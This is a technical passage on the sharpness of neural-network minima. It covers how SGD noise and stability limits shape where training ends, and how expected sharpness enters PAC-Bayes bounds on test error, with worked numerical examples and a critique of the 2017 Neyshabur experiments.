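Take minima A and B from the comparison of average and worst-case sharpness, with 10,000 weights each. A has one eigenvalue of 100, and B has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.2. For a total noise variance of 1:

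| | tr(HΣ) at A | tr(HΣ) at B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Noise only along the steepest directions | 100 | 0.2 |

Uniform noise disturbs minimum B twice as much as minimum A, but noise along the steepest directions disturbs A 500 times as much as B. A training run with noise along the steepest directions leaves A quickly and may stay at B, even though B has the higher expected sharpness.

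SGD's noise tends to align with the curvature of the loss. An example whose predictions are sensitive to certain weights produces large gradients along those weights and also makes the loss curve steeply along them. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed output layer. In such networks with 32, 128 and 512 hidden units, tr(HΣ) was larger for SGD's noise than for isotropic noise of equal variance, and the ratio between the two grew with width.

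Their analysis covers only the start of an escape. Under their formula, for a quadratic bowl and noise of constant size, the average loss stops rising once it reaches (η/4) tr(Σ) above the minimum. Higher curvature makes the loss rise faster but does not change this limit, and in this model the run never leaves the bowl.

### Where SGD can settle

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, supplied a condition for leaving. They considered networks trained with squared error that can fit the data perfectly. There each example's gradient is proportional to its remaining error, so SGD's noise vanishes at a perfect fit and grows as the loss rises. If the noise were exactly aligned with the Hessian, Σ would be about (2L/B)H, where L is the current loss and B the batch size. Putting this into the formula above gives an average loss after one step of at least

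(η²/B) ‖H‖_F² × L

where ‖H‖_F is the Hessian's Frobenius norm. When the factor in front of L is above 1, any small disturbance grows from step to step and SGD cannot stay. To stay, it needs

‖H‖_F ≤ √(B/μ) / η

Here μ measures how well the noise lines up with curvature, and equals 1 for exact alignment. Smaller batches and larger learning rates both lower the ceiling. With η = 0.1, B = 100 and μ = 1, the ceiling is 100. At a minimum with twice that norm, the loss grows by a factor of 4 per step, so a loss of 10⁻⁶ reaches about 1 in ten steps. Wu and colleagues saw escapes this fast after switching from full-batch descent to SGD with the same learning rate.

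Full-batch descent limits only the largest eigenvalue, to 2/η. Many moderately steep directions can stay within that limit at once, so the Frobenius norm of a network with 11,330 weights could be as high as 2,100 at η = 0.1. Uniform noise that grew with the loss would limit the trace instead of the Frobenius norm, but that limit rises with the number of weights, because most of the noise's variance is in flat directions.

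The ceiling is consistent with the direction of the large-batch finding, though it applies to squared error and plain SGD, and Keskar and colleagues used cross-entropy and Adam. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 256 to 5,000 at a fixed learning rate would raise the ceiling by a factor of 4.4. But smaller batches do not always have the lower ceiling. Johannsen raised the learning rate along with the batch size, to 0.005 for batches of 32 and 0.08 for batches of 1,024. The ceilings, again with μ = 1, are about 1,130 and 400, so the large-batch run ended at the sharper point despite its lower ceiling. The largest eigenvalues Johannsen measured, 0.19 and 2.24, are also far below the stability limits for full-batch descent at those learning rates, so stability probably did not decide where either run ended.

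This theorem limits the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, whereas expected sharpness at small σ depends on the Hessian's trace. Wu and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm hardly changed as they enlarged a network, while the trace rose considerably. A larger network can thus have a higher expected sharpness even when SGD is equally close to its stability limit in both. In their tests on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, the theorem's upper bound was close to the measured norm for VGG-16 and VGG-19. The theorem rules out endpoints above the bound, but it gives no reason to expect SGD to reach the flattest of those below it.

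### When SGD ends in a sharper place

Huang and Deng conclude that SGD usually ends at a flatter point than full-batch descent at the same learning rate, but that uneven noise in the labels can reverse this. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) explain both results for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices and have no ReLUs. They measure sharpness by the Hessian trace, so their results apply directly to expected sharpness at small σ.

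With small learning rates, SGD drifts along the set of perfect solutions towards the ones where gradients vary least between batches. For squared error, the Hessian trace sums how strongly each output responds to the weights. The gradient variation is the same sum with each output weighted by the variance of its label noise. If all outputs have equally noisy labels, the two sums are proportional and SGD ends at the flattest solution. If one output's labels are much noisier than the rest, SGD ends where that output responds weakly, even if another output responds strongly there.

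In the simplest case, with two layers, two outputs and standardised inputs, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a trace of 8 when both outputs have equal label noise. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, the trace is 18.7, and at a hundred times it is 146. The flattest solution has a trace of 8 in all three cases. They saw the same tendency towards sharper solutions in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. In a linear network, the trace stopped rising when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent. Their theory covers only small learning rates, so larger ones might restore the preference for flat solutions.

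They also point out that judging a training method by how sharpness changes over a run can be misleading. In their model, SGD ends at the same sharpness wherever it starts, so it appears biased toward sharpness when a run begins in a flat place and toward flatness when it begins in a sharp one. Zhu and colleagues deliberately began at a sharp endpoint, so the fall in SGD's curve is weak evidence by itself. The contrast with the uniform-noise runs is stronger evidence, because those runs began at the same weights and did not move.

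### Language-model pre-training

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models of 93 and 170 million weights, based on the LLaMA-2 design, on a large collection of web text. They define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, not as an average over noise. They also plotted the loss along one random Gaussian direction from each saved checkpoint. Each plot in effect shows the loss for a single noise draw at many scales. This is closer to expected sharpness than the eigenvalue is, but they did not average over draws.

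Training had two phases in these experiments. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was very low at the random starting weights and jumped after the first update, then fell steeply as the plots along the random direction widened. Runs that reached their full learning rate within 16 steps, while the loss was still steep, had spikes and plateaus in the training loss, which explains why practitioners raise the learning rate gradually. The warm-up needed grew in proportion to the peak learning rate, up to a peak of 2⁻⁸.

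Later in training, the noise scale governs the shape of the basin. Zhou and colleagues use "noise scale" for a quantity τ proportional to η/B, which has nothing to do with the σ of expected sharpness. Their theory treats training as a random process in which the chance of ending in a basin falls as

L + (τ/2) log det H

rises, where L is the loss at the bottom and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose one basin is deeper by 0.01 and another has half the curvature in 100 directions. Halving 100 eigenvalues lowers the sum of logarithms by 69, so the wider basin is the likelier endpoint if τ is above about 0.0003, and the deeper one if τ is below that. The derivation assumes a tiny learning rate and a particular form of gradient noise.

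The experiments agree with the broad prediction. With a fixed learning rate and 20,480 steps, runs with batches of 0.49 million tokens ended in wider basins, and runs with batches of 7.8 million tokens ended in deeper ones. Multiplying the batch size by 16, dividing the learning rate by 16, or changing each by a factor of 4 gave nearly identical loss curves, as expected if only the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, matters.

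The deeper basins had the lower loss on held-out text, the opposite of what the large-batch finding suggests. The comparison is uneven because the larger batches used 16 times as many tokens, about 160 billion in all, and the smaller batches made faster progress per token. The goal also differs, because Keskar and colleagues compared networks that had already fitted their training data, while a language model in pre-training is still reducing its loss, and a small rise in L can outweigh any benefit of a wider basin. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late. A run that did so used about a quarter of the data and reached nearly the same final loss as one that used 7.8 million tokens per batch throughout.

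### Reaching a flat endpoint without a preference for flatness

Ending in a flat region does not show that flatness itself steered the run there. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler explanation, which is that runs commonly end in flat basins because those basins have enormous volume.

Huang and colleagues first showed that solutions that generalize poorly lie near the path SGD takes. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points, and after every tenth epoch of SGD they started a second run from the current weights, with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on additional examples. These second runs all reached almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. SGD itself ended at 98.5% test accuracy. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy with ordinary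 training and 28.2% with the extra loss term, and both versions reached 100% on the training images. The bad endpoints were much sharper in plots of the loss along random directions scaled to the size of the network's filters.

The volume of a basin grows as its radius to the power n, where n is the number of weights. With 10,000 weights, a basin that is 1% narrower in every direction has about 10⁻⁴⁴ times the volume. A process that moved at random until it reached a low-loss region would almost certainly end in a wide one. In support of this, Huang and colleagues trained the VGG13 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which used no gradients. Every network did far better on test images than a linear model, which had 49% accuracy.

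Volume does not explain everything. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training with uniform noise had not left the sharp endpoint after thousands of steps, while training with SGD's noise left it almost at once. But volume does weaken the inference that a flat endpoint reflects a special property of SGD. It also leaves open why flat endpoints do better on new data. Huang and colleagues explain this as Fan and colleagues do, by the class boundaries of such networks running far from the training examples.

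## How the measure enters a bound on test error

Neyshabur and colleagues based their theoretical argument for expected sharpness on the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits the average test error of a network with random noise in its weights. One term in the bound is expected sharpness, and another depends on the size of the weights. The bound is valid, but it is usually far above 100% error at the small noise scales that researchers often use to measure sharpness.

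### The cost of choosing a network after seeing the data

Take a classifier that someone fixed before collecting any training data. Its error on m random examples is an ordinary sample estimate of its error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data is higher by at most

√( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about half a percentage point.

Training invalidates the estimate, because it selects a network for its fit to those same examples. The simplest correction is the union bound. If training picks one of N networks that were all fixed in advance, allowing each a failure probability of δ/N keeps the chance of any failure at most δ. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ). With a million candidates, the margin rises from 0.55 to 1.3 percentage points.

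The networks can have unequal shares of the failure probability, as long as the shares add up to 1 and are set before anyone looks at the data. If network h has share P(h), its bound contains an extra term ln(1/P(h)). A network with a description of b bits can have a share of 2^−b, which makes the term b ln 2. This is how Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's short descriptions lead to a guarantee.

Weights that can take any value cause a problem, because every single setting then has a share of zero and an infinite cost. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this by bounding the average error of networks drawn from a distribution Q around the trained weights. The distribution P that replaces the shares is the prior, and Q is the posterior. The cost becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

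KL(Q‖P) = the average, over networks drawn from Q, of ln( q / p )

where q and p are the densities of Q and P at the drawn network. If Q covers a region to which P gives a fair share, the cost is finite. This is why noise appears in the argument at all: without it, the guarantee would be empty.

### From the bound to expected sharpness

Neyshabur and colleagues draw the random network by adding noise ν to the trained weights w. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

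E[L(w + ν)] ≤ E[L̂(w + ν)] + 4√( (KL + ln(2m/δ)) / m )

Here L is the loss on new data and L̂, as before, is the training loss. Adding and subtracting the training loss of the network without noise gives

E[L(w + ν)] ≤ L̂(w) + { E[L̂(w + ν)] − L̂(w) } + 4√( (KL + ln(2m/δ)) / m )

The part in braces is expected sharpness.

The KL term has a simple form when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the prior is a Gaussian of the same width centred on zero. At a noisy weight vector w + ν, the logarithm of q/p is

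( ‖w + ν‖² − ‖ν‖² ) / 2σ² = ( ‖w‖² + 2w·ν ) / 2σ²

The product w·ν averages to zero, so the KL term is ‖w‖²/2σ² and the bound becomes

E[L(w + ν)] ≤ L̂(w) + expected sharpness + 4√( (‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ)) / m )

The last term alone bounds the noisy network's generalisation gap, E[L(w + ν)] − E[L̂(w + ν)], and it does not contain the sharpness. Sharpness appears only because the bound is written in terms of the training loss of the network without noise. At a fixed σ, flatness reduces the upper bound on the noisy test loss but does not change the bound on the noisy gap. Flatness matters more when it allows a larger σ, because a larger σ shrinks the last term.

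Take 50,000 training examples, a squared weight norm of 100 and δ = 0.05, so that ln(2m/δ) is 14.5.

| Noise scale σ | KL term | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1.27 |
| 0.3 | 556 | 0.43 |

The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bounds in the first two rows are vacuous, meaning that they rule nothing out. The last term falls below 1 only when σ is above about 0.13. If the network has a million weights, a squared norm of 100 means that a typical weight is about 0.01, so the noise must be about 13 times as large as a typical weight. The bound is informative only if the network still fits its training data under that noise. Zhu and colleagues measured sharpness at σ = 0.01, where the last term for this network is 12.6.

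### How the noise scale balances sharpness and norm

A larger σ raises expected sharpness and lowers the KL term. The best compromise follows from the small-noise formula, (σ²/2) tr(H), if that formula still holds at the σ in question. Leaving out the small logarithm, the two terms to minimise are

(σ²/2) tr(H) + 4‖w‖ / ( σ√(2m) )

Setting the slope with respect to σ to zero gives

σ³ = 4‖w‖ / ( √(2m) tr(H) )

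and at that σ the sum of the two terms is

3 ( ‖w‖² tr(H) / m )^(1/3)

With the same norm and number of examples as before:

| Hessian trace | Best σ | Sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.75 |

The bound is vacuous once the trace exceeds about 18.

The result depends on the product of the squared norm and the trace, which explains why Neyshabur and colleagues argue that sharpness should be considered together with the norm. When normalisation layers make the output independent of the scale of the weights, multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the squared norm by 100 and divides the trace by 100, so the product stays the same. Including the norm does not correct for rescaling one layer against another, which can raise both factors at once.

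Neyshabur and colleagues preferred to plot sharpness against the KL term over a range of noise scales σ rather than pick the best σ numerically, because the bound does not combine its two terms tightly.

### What the guarantee covers

The bound limits the average test loss of networks with noisy weights, not the test loss of the trained network. It would also hold for the trained network if noise raised the test loss on average, as it usually does in practice, but the theorem does not require this. A minimum of the training loss may not be a minimum of the test loss. If the test loss were high only in a small region around the trained weights w, that region would barely affect the average over noise that spreads far beyond it.

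The theorem also requires a loss with an upper limit. Cross-entropy has none, so expected sharpness can enter the bound only if it is computed from the error rate or from a loss capped and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Much of the work on sharpness uses plain cross-entropy, so the sharpness values it reports cannot be used in the formula above.

### Choosing the noise after training

The prior must not depend on the data, and in the Gaussian form the prior has the same σ as the noise. Trying several values of σ on the trained network and reporting the best one breaks this condition, but a union bound over a preset list of values corrects for it. Jiang and colleagues, whose inverse version of the measure searches for the largest tolerable σ, used a list of fewer than 20,000 values. The union bound then adds at most ln 20,000, or about 10, to the logarithm. In the example above with σ = 0.3,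 this raises the last term only from 0.427 to 0.431.

Magnitude-scaled noise is harder to fit into the bound. For noise with standard deviation σ_i = α|w_i| + β on weight i, Neyshabur and colleagues give the KL term as Σ w_i²/2σ_i². This assumes a prior with the same standard deviations as the noise, so the prior depends on the size of every trained weight, and no short list of preset values can cover a million such sizes. When β is zero, the term also no longer depends on the weights' values, because each weight contributes exactly 1/2α² and the sum over n weights is always n/2α².

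Jiang and colleagues avoid the million numbers by giving the prior a single variance for all weights. Their derivation goes as follows:

1. Give weight i noise of variance σ′²w_i² + ε², with ε = 0.001.
2. Centre the prior on the starting weights w₀ and leave its variance σ_P² open.
3. Write down the KL divergence between the two Gaussians and find the σ_P² that makes it smallest.
4. Put that value back into the KL divergence.

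Step 3 gives

σ_P² = ε² + (σ′² + 1) ‖w − w₀‖² / n

and after step 4 the KL term is ½ Σ ln(σ_P²/s_i), where s_i is the noise variance of weight i. Their final formula makes s_i grow with the distance of each weight from its starting value, although their text scales the noise to the weight itself.

The prior variance σ_P² from step 3 depends on the trained weights, so the theorem does not apply as it stands. The +10 in the formula covers the search over noise scales, but there is no separate term for the choice of σ_P². Because σ_P² is a single number, this can be fixed. One could round it to the nearest entry in a preset list whose entries are 1% apart, then take another union bound over the list. By my estimate, the rounding raises the KL term by at most about 6 for a million weights, and a list of 20,000 entries adds another 10.

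A more basic difficulty is that the KL term grows with the number of weights. If all n weights have the same size, ε is negligible and the prior is centred on zero, the KL term is (n/2) ln(1 + 1/σ′²). For a million weights and noise as large as the weights (σ′ = 1), it is about 347,000, or about seven times the number of training examples in CIFAR-10.

### A bound that is not vacuous

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, showed that PAC-Bayes bounds on test error can fall below 1 for networks with far more weights than examples. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then minimised the bound itself by adjusting the centre of the noise (initially the SGD weights), a separate noise variance for each weight, and the variance of the prior. This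 took 200,000 steps for the networks trained on true labels.

The extra freedom matters because of how the KL term treats each weight. With noise variance s_i and prior variance λ, weight i costs

½ [ s_i/λ − 1 − ln(s_i/λ) + (w_i − w₀_i)²/λ ]

A weight adds nothing to the bound's KL term if it has not moved from the prior's centre w₀ and its noise is as wide as the prior. The optimisation can therefore widen the noise on weights that hardly affect the training error and keep it narrow on the others.

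Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random starting weights w₀, which is legitimate because they drew w₀ before training. A rough calculation shows how much this can reduce the KL divergence in the bound. They drew the starting weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations, so in a network with 471,000 weights the squared norm of w₀ is about 580. Under a prior centred on zero, with the variance at which their optimisation began (0.0025), the starting weights alone would add about 120,000 to the KL divergence, more than twice the number of training examples. With the prior centred on w₀, this term depends only on how far training moved the weights.

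They chose the prior variance from a preset list with steps of 1% and used a union bound to account for the choice. They also estimated the noisy network's training error from 150,000 random draws and allowed for the sampling error. The final bounds hold with probability 0.965.

| Network | Weights | Noisy training error | Noisy test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
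| Three hidden layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

Without noise, the networks trained on true labels had training errors of at most 0.002, so the optimisation raised the error by nearly three percentage points in exchange for wider noise. That rise is essentially an expected sharpness, measured in error rate, with a noise scale fitted to each weight. The bounds grow slowly with network size. Using five times as many weights raised the KL term from 5,144 to 8,558. On random labels the KL term was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

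Part of the success comes from a tighter form of the theorem. Dziugaite and Roy used a version that limits

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where q is the noisy training error and p is the noisy test error. This expression must be at most (KL + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1), plus the small cost of the list, and a computer then solves for the largest p that satisfies the limit. Putting the KL term of 5,144 for the smallest network into other forms of the bound gives much weaker results.

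| Form of the bound | Limit on noisy test error |
|---|---|
| q + 4√((KL + ln(2m/δ))/m), as in the Gaussian form above | 1.25 |
| q + √(qK) + K, with K = 2(KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1) | 0.29 |
| q + √(C/2), where C is the limit in the solved form | 0.24 |
| Solving for p exactly | 0.16 |

Neyshabur and colleagues derived their simpler bound from the tighter one in the second row. When the noisy training error is close to zero, the tighter bound shrinks in proportion to KL/m instead of its square root. In the earlier example at σ = 0.1, a noisy training loss of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.35 with the tighter bound and 1.32 with the simpler one. The conclusion about large noise still holds, since K stays above 1 until σ reaches about 0.045, more than four times a typical weight in a network with a million weights.

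The 16% limit is still about five times the noisy network's test error of 3.4%. Without noise, the trained network had a test error of 1.8%, but the theorem does not cover that case, and Dziugaite and Roy left extending the result to networks without noise for later work. The task was also easy, with two classes. Jiang and colleagues could not repeat the optimisation for their thousands of image classifiers because it needed too much computation.

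### Fitting the noise to the curvature

Wang and colleagues replaced the long optimisation with a formula for the best noise on each weight. They started from a version of the bound with an adjustable constant β:

E[L(w + ν)] ≤ E[L̂(w + ν)] + (KL + ln(1/δ))/β + β/2m

In their Gaussian version the prior has variance τ around zero, where τ is at least the squared norm of the weights. If one ignores changes in the Hessian near the trained weights, the noise variance that minimises the right-hand side is

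s_i = 1 / ( βH_ii + 1/τ )

where H_ii is the second derivative for weight i. Weights with high curvature get little noise, and weights with none get noise as wide as the prior. Putting this back in, the sharpness and KL terms together come to

(1/β) [ ½ Σ_i ln(1 + τβH_ii) + ‖w‖²/2τ ]

This sum depends on both the total curvature and how it is spread over the weights. For example, suppose a network has a million weights with a squared norm of 100, a Hessian trace of 100, 50,000 training examples, τ = 100 and β = 20,000. If 1,000 weights have all the curvature, at 0.1 each, the bound adds about 0.5 to the training loss. If all the weights share it equally, at 0.0001 each, the bound adds about 133. Noise with the same variance on every weight adds 1.75 in both cases.

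The first result is out of reach of the actual theorem. It gives the 999,000 flat weights noise with a standard deviation of 10, a thousand times their typical size. The proof by Wang and colleagues covers only noise that stays in a small neighbourhood of the trained weights, where it assumes that the loss is convex and the Hessian changes slowly. Under those limits even a flat weight has a cost. Their main theorem, which uses uniformly distributed noise, adds a term of the order of

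√( (n + Σ_i ln(τ_i/σ_i) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

to the training loss, where τ_i and σ_i are now the widths of the prior and the noise for weight i. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the n alone makes this about 4.5, so the theorem is vacuous for the large networks it was meant to explain.

Wang and colleagues also argue that rescaling hardly affects their bound, since the curvature appears inside a logarithm. The effect is small for each weight, but it can add up across a layer. Rescaling that multiplies one layer's curvature by 100 adds about 2.3 to the sum for each of its weights with noticeable curvature, and subtracts about 2.3 for each such weight in the layer whose curvature shrinks. These changes cancel if the two layers have equally many such weights, but if one layer has 900,000 more, the sum changes by about 2 million.

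They turned the formula into a practical score by replacing the second derivatives with averages of squared gradients. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both the score and the gap between test and training loss rose with the batch size. They describe these experiments as heuristic and not rigorous.

### Tight bounds and correct rankings

A bound can hold for every network and still rank them wrongly, because it may be looser for some networks than for others. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, with magnitude-scaled noise, the flatness part alone (1/σ′²) had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.36 with the generalisation gap. The full bound built on the same noise, with the prior centred on zero, had −0.17. Among networks that differed only in depth, the correlation was 0.90 for the flatness part and −0.91 for the full bound, the same as for a count of the weights. Deeper networks in this collection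 had smaller gaps, but the KL term sums a contribution from every weight, so the bound was largest where the gap was smallest. Jiang and colleagues point out that almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current deep-learning tasks, so proving a bound is not evidence that the quantity in it causes good generalisation.

In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues announced a PAC-Bayes bound that depends on their Fisher-based sharpness, tr(G⁻¹H), instead of the Hessian trace. In theory, this removes the dependence on rescaling. But the bound may again depend on the number of weights, since tr(G⁻¹H) equals that number at every solution of a logistic regression without redundant weights.

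Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that even a numerically tight bound may reveal little about why a network generalises. They examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues (2022), which were then the tightest known. These bounds start from the training error of a network compressed by storing its weights at low precision. That error was large, and it grew towards the compressed network's test error as the training set grew. The KL term hardly changed with the number of examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most of the tightness therefore came from a training error that was already high, not from a small complexity term.

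Zhang and Louis found a related weakness in the version of the bound closest to the one that uses expected sharpness. This version uses Gaussian noise and a prior centred on zero. For ResNet-50 classifiers trained with the same settings, it gave nearly identical values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely.

Another PAC-Bayes bound in their comparison did vary with the difficulty of the data. Its complexity term is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. If that probability is e^−5,000, the term is 5,000, by the same rule as the ln(1/P(h)) at the start of the argument. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound was close to the test error and ranked the datasets in the right order.

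Zhang and Louis compute that probability by approximating the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide random networks. The result depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimiser or the weights where training ended. The bound therefore has no term for sharpness, and it is the same for two networks with the same architecture that fit the same data, even if they perform differently on new examples.

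## What the 2017 experiments found

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether sharpness and norm change in the right direction when a network does better or worse on new data. They could not judge the two quantities by the value of the PAC-Bayes bound, which was far too loose to be informative about the networks they trained. A complexity measure had to be higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true ones, fall when extra hidden units lowered the test error, and, when different training methods all reached zero training error, be lower for the solutions that did better on new data.

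Two of the three experiments used a version of the VGG image classifier with eight convolutional layers, batch normalisation, dropout and about 5 million weights. All the networks were trained using SGD with batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay. The noise added to measure expected sharpness grew with the size of each weight.

### True labels against random labels

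Neyshabur and colleagues trained the VGG network on subsets of CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. Zhang and colleagues had used the same comparison the year before.

"Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning" also predicted how a network's complexity should change with the size of the training set. Nothing in an image helps to predict a random label, so the weights have to store it. With ten classes, this takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per image, so 5,000 images need about 17,000 bits and 50,000 need about 166,000. Complexity should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of randomly labelled images. It should grow much more slowly with true labels, because a network that has learned what a truck looks like needs to store little for each new truck.

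Worst-case sharpness did not consistently distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. The random-label networks were sharper on the larger training sets, as expected, but the true-label networks were sharper on the smaller ones. The paper attributes the reversal to "networks of smaller size", but the plot varies the number of training images while the architecture stays the same.

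Neyshabur and colleagues then calculated each network's expected sharpness and KL term at a range of noise levels and plotted one against the other. The curves for true labels were much lower than those for random labels, and adding training images raised the random-label curves far more. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, the random-label networks had a larger KL term.

Four measures that used only norms also passed, with higher values for random labels than for true labels at every training-set size. Neyshabur and colleagues divided each norm by the network's margin, the difference between the correct class's score and the next highest score, because training towards zero cross-entropy keeps increasing both the weights and the outputs. This experiment therefore does not show that sharpness adds anything to the norm.

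Passing the random-label test is a modest achievement. A network that fits random labels in ten classes has a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points, so any tight bound on the gap must be large for that network. Tsuzuku and colleagues later used a similar argument to justify testing their normalised sharpness on random labels, and the measure passed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Why they plotted two numbers

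Varying the noise level gives each network a curve in a plot of sharpness against the KL term. If one network's curve lies entirely below another's, its sharpness is lower at every value of the KL term, regardless of how the two quantities are weighted.

Neyshabur and colleagues chose these plots over a single number because they thought the bound combined its two terms too loosely, even in the tighter version that Dziugaite and Roy used. The scale of the plots supports this view. The sharpness axis ends at 0.3, while the KL axis in the published paper runs to 3 × 10⁸. With 50,000 training images, a KL term of 10⁸ adds about 180 to a bound on a loss that cannot exceed 1, so sharpness would make no visible difference to the sum. The last term of the bound would fall below 1 only if the KL term were under about 3,000, which is a hundred-thousandth of the length of the KL axis.

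The plots have a weakness of their own, which follows from how the authors calculated the KL term. For noise with standard deviation α(10|w_i| + 1) on weight i, they used

KL = N/α², with N = Σ_i ( w_i / (10|w_i| + 1) )²

This omits a factor of ½, which does not affect any ranking. When the noise is small, expected sharpness is (α²/2)C, where C is the Hessian trace weighted for this kind of noise. Multiplying the two cancels α:

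expected sharpness × KL = NC/2

As long as the small-noise formula holds, the single number NC determines the whole curve. Two hypothetical networks with the same N illustrate how this affects the comparison at a sharpness of 0.05.

| Network | N | C | α at sharpness 0.05 | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100,000 | 0.0010 | 1 × 10⁸ |
| B | 100 | 200,000 | 0.0007 | 2 × 10⁸ |

Network B has twice the KL term of network A, even though their weights are equally large by the measure N. Network B has more curvature, so it reaches a sharpness of 0.05 with less noise, and less noise means a larger KL term. The larger "norms" of the random-label networks could therefore come from larger weights, greater expected sharpness, or both.

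Neyshabur and colleagues did not report a comparison of the networks' expected sharpness at one fixed α, which would help to separate these explanations. Their evidence that sharpness alone is not enough comes from worst-case sharpness. Their joint plots both replace the worst case with an average and add the norm, so either change could explain the improvement.

### Good and bad solutions with zero training error

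The second experiment compared networks that fit the same training images but performed differently on new ones. Each VGG network was trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of other CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The size of the confusion set varied between networks. Every network classified all 10,000 correctly labelled images correctly, but test error rose as the confusion set grew.

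The norms rose along with the test error. Worst-case sharpness again did poorly. In the joint plot, networks with higher test error had a larger KL term at the same expected sharpness, as hoped.

However, the test concerns solutions that different training methods find for the same data, whereas these networks were trained by the same method on different data. A network trained with 10,000 extra random labels has about 33,000 more bits to memorise, so any quantity that grows with the amount memorised would pass the test, as it would in the random-label experiment. The paper also does not state whether sharpness was calculated on the 10,000 correctly labelled images or on everything the network had fitted.

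Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, defend experiments of this kind. They also produced bad solutions by adding misleading data, and they argue that the large difference between good and useless solutions is what needs explaining. In their tests, ordinary training choices mattered much less. Replacing full-batch gradient descent with SGD on 10,000 MNIST images raised the test accuracy of three networks by at most 1.5 percentage points. A ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 79.1% to 84.6% across four ways of drawing the random starting weights.

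They also proved a theorem for networks with one hidden layer that, like the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, involves both weight size and curvature. The theorem gives an upper bound on how steeply the output changes with the input, on average. The bound is the sum of two terms. One depends on the norm of the weights into the hidden units. When the training error is small, the other depends on the curvature of the loss with respect to those units' biases.

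Studying large contrasts is reasonable if the question is why neural networks generalise at all. But a measure that distinguishes a good classifier from one that guesses may not distinguish 79% accuracy from 85%, and someone choosing between two training runs cares about the smaller difference.

### Wider networks

The third experiment goes back to Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro's *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST images reduced to 100 pixels. Networks with 32 hidden units already had zero training error, but test error kept falling as the number of units increased.

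Test error might fall with width because wider networks can represent the digits better. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network with only four hidden units on all the data, including the test images, and then changed every label to match its predictions. A network with four units could now get every label right, so additional units could not improve the fit. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point of zero training error, even when 5% of these labels were changed at random. On the original labels, penalizing large weights improved the results slightly, but test error still fell with width. The researchers suggested that training favours solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with small norms, and that wider networks contain more of them.

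In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment, without batch normalisation or dropout, to see whether their measures would fall with the test error. The joint curves of sharpness and KL fell for networks of up to 128 hidden units. Test error kept falling beyond that width, but the curves did not.

None of the norm-based measures explained the improvement either. All of them fell up to 128 hidden units, after which two began to rise. The spectral norm rose beyond 512 units. The ℓ2-path norm, which adds up the squared products of the weights along every path from input to output, looked more promising. But the bound that justifies it also multiplies by the number of hidden units, and with that factor included it failed too.

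Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, traced part of the problem to the random starting weights. In networks with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10, the norm of the hidden layer's weights eventually grew with width, but the distance those weights moved during training shrank. After training, the weights of narrow networks were almost at right angles to their starting values, while those of wide networks still pointed in nearly the same direction. A KL term centred on zero, like the one in the 2017 plots, counts the starting weights as complexity.

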